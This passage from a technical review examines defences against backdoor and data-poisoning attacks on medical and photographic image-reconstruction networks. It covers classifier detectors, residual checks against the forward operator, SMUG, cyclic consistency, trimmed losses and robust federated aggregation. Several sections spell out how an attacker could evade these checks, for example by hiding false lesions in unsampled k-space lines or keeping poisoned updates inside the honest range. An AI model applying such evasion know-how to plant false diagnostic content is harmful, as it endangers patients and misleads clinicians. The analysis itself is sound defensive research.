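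Such comparisons are usually small. In one that Mai and colleagues describe, two neuroradiologists read 66 pairs of brain examinations, each with one examination from a two-minute protocol with machine-learning reconstruction and one from a ten-minute protocol. The main diagnosis agreed in 65 pairs. In the other pair, a tiny possible stroke was less conspicuous on the fast scan, partly because its slices were thicker. If a poisoned network harmed one patient in a hundred, a sample of 66 patients would have about an even chance of including no one who was harmed.

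## Defences and how well they work

Most backdoor detectors are designed for classifiers. Three well-known ones, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Spectral Signatures, depend on class labels, and *I2I Backdoor* notes that they do not apply directly to networks that output images.

Neural Cleanse inspects a trained classifier. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier choose that label for almost any input. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label needs a much smaller pattern than the others. A reconstruction network has no list of possible outputs to test, and the defender doesn't know which picture or lesion the attacker chose. Searching for any small pattern that changes the output a lot would not help much, because unpoisoned networks have such patterns too. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang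 and Akçakaya, 2025) reports that an evasion attack on an unpoisoned MRI network reduced PSNR to 16 dB on 75 knee slices.

STRIP inspects inputs at the time of use. It blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and classifies each blend. The labels normally vary, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. Reconstruction networks output images instead of labels, so a version for them needs another measure of how much the outputs vary.

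Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned examples in the training set. It takes all the examples with one label, computes the network's internal features for each, and finds the direction in which the features vary most. Poisoned examples tend to lie far out along that direction because they are a minority that differs from the rest. Reconstruction data has no class labels to group examples by, and across a whole MRI dataset, the direction of greatest variation is more likely to reflect anatomy or scanner type than poisoning.

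### Tests on backdoored photo networks

The most direct evidence comes from *I2I Backdoor* and *BadSR*, which both propose attacks and share two authors, Wenbo Jiang and Hongwei Li. As a result, nobody working on defence chose or tuned the defences tested. All the tests used photographs.

I2I first tested whether reducing the number of brightness levels in the input would round the trigger away. The backdoor stayed strong. In a related experiment, which used a backdoored DPIR denoiser to produce a hidden picture, cutting the input from eight bits per pixel to four lowered the SSIM between the output and that picture only from 0.989 to 0.981. This is expected because four bits leave 16 levels, 17 units apart on a scale of 255, so rounding typically changes a pixel by about 5 units, while the trigger can change it by up to 15.

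Compressing the input did more damage to the backdoor, but it damaged clean images even more. In the hidden-picture experiment, reducing the compression quality to 40% lowered the SSIM to 0.942. Both defences need little computation and no knowledge of the attack. However, an attacker who expects them can design a trigger that survives them, as Sun and colleagues did for blurring in contrastive learning.

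Fine-tuning means training the suspect network further on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. The I2I paper tested this using clean images amounting to 10% of the original training set. After 50 epochs, triggered outputs from all five denoising networks still matched the bug picture with an SSIM of at least 0.998. This is probably because clean images never contain the trigger and the network already handles them well, so the training loss does little to change the weights that respond to the trigger. The paper does not report results for more clean data or larger training steps, which might erase more of the backdoor but would also risk worse performance on clean images.

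They also adapted STRIP by blending the suspicious image with 400 clean ones and measuring how similar the outputs were with LPIPS. The test could not tell clean images from triggered ones because both gave almost the same distribution of distances. They tested one network, DPIR, with one trigger. They explain that blending destroys the optimised trigger, so the network reconstructs the blended images normally. Blending with equal weights would halve the trigger's strength, and at half strength the trigger provides no evidence in the earlier one-scene example.

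A detector could exploit that fragility by looking for sudden changes in output instead of unusually similar outputs. Adding a weak overlay to a triggered image might suddenly change the output from a bug to a normal photograph, whereas the output for a clean image should change gradually. The attacker could respond by training the backdoor on weakened triggers too, at the risk of more false activations on clean images.

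The only defence that clearly reduced the I2I attack's success was adversarial training of the classifiers and object detectors that read the image. Adversarial training exposes a network to worst-case input changes during training, here of up to 4 out of 255 per pixel. It was tested on the version of the attack that adds a misleading pattern to the denoised photograph. The attack's success rate fell from 72–86% to 36–46% for classifiers, and from 68–87% to 45–60% for detectors. The defence also lowered classification accuracy by about 2.8 points and mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, by about 3.1 points. It does not protect a radiologist looking at the image, and an attacker could try to prepare the pattern against adversarially trained classifiers.

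*BadSR* instead tests defences that the developer applies to the data before training. The attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time on every network after the bit depth of all the low-resolution inputs in the poisoned dataset was reduced, compared with 81–88% without the defence. With JPEG compression, success declined gradually as quality fell, with a sharp drop on ESRGAN. *BadSR* argues that developers of super-resolution networks would avoid such heavy compression because it ruins the data.

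BadSR processed only the inputs and left the disguised targets unchanged, but most of the attack's success seems to come from those targets. Compressing the targets might remove the hidden features, but it would also teach the network to produce compressed-looking images.

### Checking training pairs against the forward operator

A reconstruction developer has a tool that classifier developers lack. The forward operator A predicts what the measurements should look like for any image, so the developer can simulate measurements from each target and compare them with the stored input:

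r = y − A(x)

In a clean pair, the residual r contains only noise. If the target is an unrelated picture, r is much larger. In fourfold super-resolution, for example, the developer would shrink each target and compare it with the low-resolution photograph. This would expose every poisoned pair in the main BadRefSR experiment, where one photograph replaced more than two thousand targets. The check needs an accurate forward operator and one simulation per pair, which takes far less compute than training.

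Disguised targets are harder to detect. BadSR's targets differ from the true images by about 3.6% of the brightness range at a typical pixel. If the changes are independent from pixel to pixel and the program shrinks images by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, the difference falls to 0.9%. The trigger in the input would add to the residual, but an attacker could avoid that by making the target agree with the triggered input.

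Noise limits the check further. Each LoDoPaB scan has 1,000 × 513 = 513,000 measurements. If the developer divides each residual by its expected noise and sums the squares, the total for an unpoisoned pair has a mean of 513,000 and a standard deviation of about √(2 × 513,000), or 1,013. A trigger of size d adds d² to the total. A trigger with d = 4, which was enough for an almost perfect backdoor in the one-scene example, adds only 16. The trigger would need a d of about 55 to raise the total by three standard deviations. Real anatomy varies, so a working trigger would need a d larger than 4, but it could still be well below 55.

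Comparing residuals across the whole dataset is more powerful, because a fixed trigger repeats and noise does not. If 10% of pairs contain a trigger with d = 4, its effective size in the average residual over all 35,820 LoDoPaB pairs is 0.1 × 4 × √35,820, or about 76, which the developer would notice. At a 1% poisoning rate, the effective size is about 8, which the developer would miss. Averaging would also blur out a trigger that differs from scan to scan. Applying Spectral Signatures to residuals instead of internal features might do better, since subtracting A(x) removes most of the anatomy.

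In MRI, a direct comparison is often difficult because many targets are magnitude images, which lack the phase that A needs. A developer with the full k-space data can avoid this by discarding the supplied pairs and generating new inputs and targets from the raw data. This removes any mismatch between input and target, but it doesn't help if the attacker altered the raw scan.

### Checking the finished image

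The same comparison works when the network is in use. A hospital can pass the reconstruction R(y) through the forward operator and compare the result with the patient's measurements. This check needs no clean training data or knowledge of the trigger.

In denoising, A leaves the image unchanged, so the output should differ from the input only by noise. Comparing the two would catch the I2I denoising backdoor that survived fine-tuning and the adapted STRIP, because its output is a picture of a bug, but the team did not test this comparison. It would probably miss the faint pattern meant for a classifier, since a small change is easy to mistake for noise.

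Undersampling creates a blind spot. In single-coil MRI, A = MF, where F is the Fourier transform and M the undersampling mask. Let n be any image whose Fourier coefficients are zero on all the recorded lines. Then

A(x + n) = MF(x) + MF(n) = A(x)

so x and x + n agree equally well with the measurements. Such images make up the null space of A. A 320 × 320 image has 102,400 Fourier coefficients, and fourfold undersampling records 25,600 of them. The other 76,800, three quarters of the total, can take any value without affecting the check.

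fastMRI's masks always keep the central lines, so the check doesn't necessarily miss three quarters of every false detail. The table gives the share of a bright patch's energy that falls on recorded lines, calculated for a mask with 26 central lines and 54 chosen at random from the other 294.

| Width of the patch across the k-space lines | Energy on recorded lines | Energy the check cannot see |
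|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 25% | 75% |
| 3 pixels | 38% | 62% |
| 10 pixels | 74% | 26% |

Most of the energy of a false mass ten pixels wide would fall where the check can detect it, but much less of the energy of a thin line or a tiny spot would. An informed attacker would therefore prefer fine details, or train the network to place false content only on lines that the scanner skips. Changing the mask from scan to scan makes this harder, because the attacker cannot predict which lines will be missing.

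More coils also help the defender. With 15 coils and fourfold undersampling, there are 3.75 times as many measurements as pixels, so in principle every change to the image affects the measurements. But coils with similar sensitivities record nearly the same information, and some changes produce signals too weak to separate from noise.

Comparing the output with the measurements is a more useful test for some networks than others. If the network's last step puts the measured lines back into the image, the output always passes, even if its content on the other lines is false. A clean-up U-Net has no such step, so a large mismatch is informative, but its normal outputs also differ somewhat from the measurements, and the threshold has to allow for that.

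### Smoothed unrolling

Researchers have tested more elaborate defences on MRI networks, but against evasion attacks, which perturb the input to a network that has not been tampered with. *SMUG* adapts randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the network's outputs. Shifting the input in many directions is meant to weaken a carefully calculated perturbation. Earlier work smoothed the entire reconstruction, but SMUG smooths only the learned denoiser and not the data-consistency steps. It does this in each of the eight rounds of the unrolled network MoDL, averaging the outputs for ten noisy copies each time. An extra training loss is used to make the denoiser's outputs more stable under noise.

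The conference version used 304 fastMRI images for training and 64 for testing, at fourfold acceleration.

| Network | Clean input | Input with random noise | Input under evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL | 29.73 dB | 28.70 dB | 22.91 dB |
| MoDL, smoothed as a whole | 29.82 dB | 29.08 dB | 23.69 dB |
| SMUG | 29.39 dB | 29.23 dB | 26.78 dB |

SMUG recovered more than half of the PSNR lost to the attack but lowered PSNR on clean images by 0.34 dB. Structural similarity rose much less, from 0.729 to 0.737.

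In a longer version of the work, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, trained on 3,000 scans, attacked the k-space data directly and proved a limit on how far a perturbation can move the output. If the noise used for smoothing has standard deviation σ, the limit stays bounded over many rounds only when

σ > Mα / √(2π)

Here M is twice the largest norm of the denoiser's output, and α depends on the forward operator and is 1 for undersampled single-coil MRI. Liang and colleagues scale k-space so that its largest components are about 1. With a Fourier transform that preserves energy, the image norm is then at least about 1, and M is at least about 2. The condition therefore requires σ to be about 0.8 or more, but the conference experiments used 0.01. At that noise level, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, so the evidence for SMUG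 is its measured results.

Neither paper tests SMUG on poisoned data. SMUG has no obvious way to reject a false target, because its training losses use whatever targets the dataset contains. If the trigger is still recognisable after smoothing, the network can learn it from the noisy copies. Smoothing might weaken a very faint trigger, but an attacker could compensate with a stronger one.

Adversarial training of the reconstruction network relates more directly to backdoors because it trains the network to produce the correct image for every input within a small distance of a clean one. If a triggered input lies within that distance, the poisoned pairs train the network to produce a different image, so the two kinds of training conflict. However, Saberi and colleagues used a distance of 0.01 of the brightness range per pixel, and the I2I trigger can reach 0.059. Covering larger triggers would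 require training against larger perturbations, which tends to blur clean images. Adversarial training is also slow because it runs an attack on every training example. Liang and colleagues used 30 steps per attack.

### Cyclic measurement consistency

At ICML 2026, Saberi and colleagues presented a three-step defence that needs no retraining and addresses what the ordinary measurement check misses.

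1. The network reconstructs an image from the real measurements.
2. The program simulates a new scan of that image, using a mask that skips different lines, and the network reconstructs it again.
3. The program compares the second image with the real measurements on the lines that the scanner recorded.

An evasion attack barely changes the recorded lines but corrupts the skipped ones, so the first image passes an ordinary check against the recorded data. Because the simulated scan samples some of the corrupted lines, the second image inherits their errors and no longer fits the original data. Saberi and colleagues describe a detector based on this difference, but they focus mainly on repair. Their program searches for a small correction to the input that makes the second image agree with the real measurements.

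The repair was tested on fastMRI knee and brain scans at fourfold acceleration, against attacks that could change each pixel of the network's input by up to 0.01. The training and running times are from the same study.

| Defence | Attacked knee scans, PSNR / SSIM | Attacked brain scans, PSNR / SSIM | Training | Reconstruction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMUG | 28.22 dB / 0.79 | 29.67 dB / 0.84 | about 26 hours | 3 seconds | 2.9 GB |
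| Adversarial training | 33.99 dB / 0.92 | 34.03 dB / 0.91 | about 20 hours | 2 seconds | 0.7 GB |
| Cyclic repair of MoDL | 35.14 dB / 0.92 | 36.41 dB / 0.95 | none | 6.8 minutes | 21.3 GB |

SMUG does much worse here than adversarial training, whereas Liang and colleagues found the two about equal against worst-case attacks. The studies used different attacks and different versions of MoDL, so it is not settled which defence works better.

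The cyclic method is slow to run. If the 6.8 minutes are for one slice, a typical fastMRI knee scan of about 36 slices would take about four hours. A hospital that only wanted to detect suspicious scans could skip the search for a correction and just run the network a few extra times, adding seconds per slice.

Saberi and colleagues tested evasion attacks by an attacker who knows about the defence and designs perturbations to mislead the network and defeat the repair at the same time. This knowledge helped the attacker little when the defender let the repair's search converge, which usually took 100 to 120 steps. The strongest attack then left the repaired images at 34.01 dB, compared with 34.69 dB for an attacker who did not know about the defence. When the defender stopped the search after ten steps, the best informed attack reduced the repaired images to 29.47 dB.

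Saberi and colleagues argue that an attacker can fool the method only by passing the cyclic check, and that passing it would mean the first reconstruction was already good. The argument assumes a clean network, and they did not test a poisoned one. A backdoored network could add the same false detail to both reconstructions.

Whether it would do so depends partly on where the trigger is. In these experiments, the simulated masks kept the 24 central k-space lines but otherwise avoided every line that the scanner had recorded. A trigger outside the centre would therefore be missing from the simulated scan. The network would then treat the false detail as ordinary, incomplete data, and the second image would probably disagree with the first. A trigger in the centre would remain, so the network would add the false detail again, this time possibly also to lines that the scanner had recorded, where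 the real measurements contradict it. The check might still detect this contradiction, but for a small lesion it could be smaller than the network's ordinary errors.

The repair step works against a narrower range of triggers because it searches only for small corrections. Morshuis and colleagues found that carefully chosen rotations can also cause MRI networks to lose diagnostic detail. If the trigger were a rotation or another ordinary feature of a scan, no small correction would remove it.

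The cyclic check would be easy to test on a backdoored MRI network because it works with any unrolled network and its code is public. The test should include triggers in the centre of k-space and false details of several sizes.

### Leaving out suspicious training pairs

Trimmed losses are meant to keep poisoned pairs from influencing training. At each step, the program computes the error on every pair in a batch, drops the few per cent with the largest errors, and trains on the rest. The developer needs a rough upper limit on the poisoning rate to decide how many to drop. The extra computation is small, but the program also drops clean pairs that are difficult to reconstruct, which may include scans showing rare diseases, metal implants or unusual anatomy.

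Trimming the training pairs with the highest error should work well against an unrelated target image, provided the developer does it from the start. The replacement pictures in the comparison from *BadSR* score 5.25 dB against the true images, while the unpoisoned LIIF network reaches 29.02 dB, so a poisoned pair starts with a squared error more than 200 times the normal level. Once a network has learned the backdoor, however, poisoned pairs can become the easiest in the dataset because they all share the same target, and trimming then removes only clean pairs.

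Dropping the pairs with the lowest scores would miss most disguised targets. The disguised targets in *BadSR* score 28.97 dB against the true images, almost the same as LIIF's ordinary error. If the disguise and the network's own errors are unrelated, their squared errors add up, and an average poisoned pair scores about 26 dB, 3 dB below a clean one. Scores also vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 3.27 dB on clean scans in the *SMUG* experiments. If scores are normally distributed with that spread, a developer who dropped the worst 10% of pairs from a dataset with 10% poison would remove only about three in ten of the poisoned pairs, lowering the poisoning rate to 7.7%. In *BadSR*, poisoning even 5% of pairs, chosen at random, gave the attack a 50% success rate.

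A false lesion could be just as hard to find. The 10 × 10 patch in the earlier PSNR example adds 0.00024 to the mean squared error, which lowers that pair's score by less than 2 dB for a network that normally scores 33 dB. A developer could trim pairs by the error in their worst small region instead of the average error over the image, but this could also remove pairs with real lesions, because networks reconstruct those small regions badly too.

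### Robust averaging in federated training

In federated training, the server can't inspect the pairs, so it has to look for suspicious updates. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers, such as the median of each weight. Suppose three honest hospitals send the values 1, 2 and 3 for one weight, and a malicious fourth sends 10. The average rises from 2 to 4. The median rises only from 2 to 2.5, the midpoint of the middle two values, and it stays there even if the attacker sends 1,000.

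The attacker still moves the result by 0.5 and can do this in every round. A careful attacker would send values within the honest range, where no rule based on outliers can identify them. This is a particular problem when defending against backdoors, which aim to change the network's response to a rare pattern without affecting its other outputs. The Karlsruhe study, in which the median helped inconsistently against weak noise, did not include a backdoor.

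Robust aggregation requires a server that can read individual updates, a majority of honest hospitals, and reasonably similar data across hospitals. If one hospital has the only low-field scanner or treats most of the children, its honest updates may look like an attack, and the server will discount the information that the shared model most needs.

### Provenance, disagreement between models and official guidance

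Provenance records show where each scan came from, who handled it and which programs changed it. Digital fingerprints of the files can reveal later edits if someone computes them when the scanner produces the data. Neither would stop the kind of insider Abtahi and colleagues describe, whose false samples would have correct records. For a downloaded network, a matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the publisher released.

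Provenance records are still useful after an alarm, because a developer can use them to retrain without the suspect source and compare the two networks. The developer can also score each source separately, which could expose the group poisoning described earlier. The main drawback is the retraining, since checking ten hospitals one at a time takes ten extra training runs. Few groups have the compute to do that for a network the size of E2E-VarNet.

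Abtahi and colleagues propose watching for disagreement between several models. In their radiology scenario, a hospital would run the current version of a diagnostic model alongside its two predecessors and models from other vendors, and radiologists would review the cases where the models disagree. The proposal is untested, and they have not estimated its computing costs or clinical feasibility.

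A hospital could reconstruct the same scan data with networks from two vendors and highlight the regions where the images differ. The networks would need separate training data, because if both were trained on the same poisoned public dataset, both could contain the backdoor and produce the same false image. A conventional reconstruction algorithm without trained weights would be a more independent comparison. Its images are worse at high acceleration, so the comparison would be more reliable for confirming a large mass than a faint lesion.

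Official documents cover the threat in general terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, updated in 2025, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole model from targeted and backdoor poisoning, and discusses mitigations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat in its January 2025 draft guidance on device software that uses AI. The taxonomy is voluntary, and FDA guidance is generally not binding.

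Abtahi and colleagues reviewed FDA guidance and privacy law in the US and Europe. They concluded that privacy rules can hinder detection, because spotting a poisoning campaign may require comparing records across patients and hospitals.
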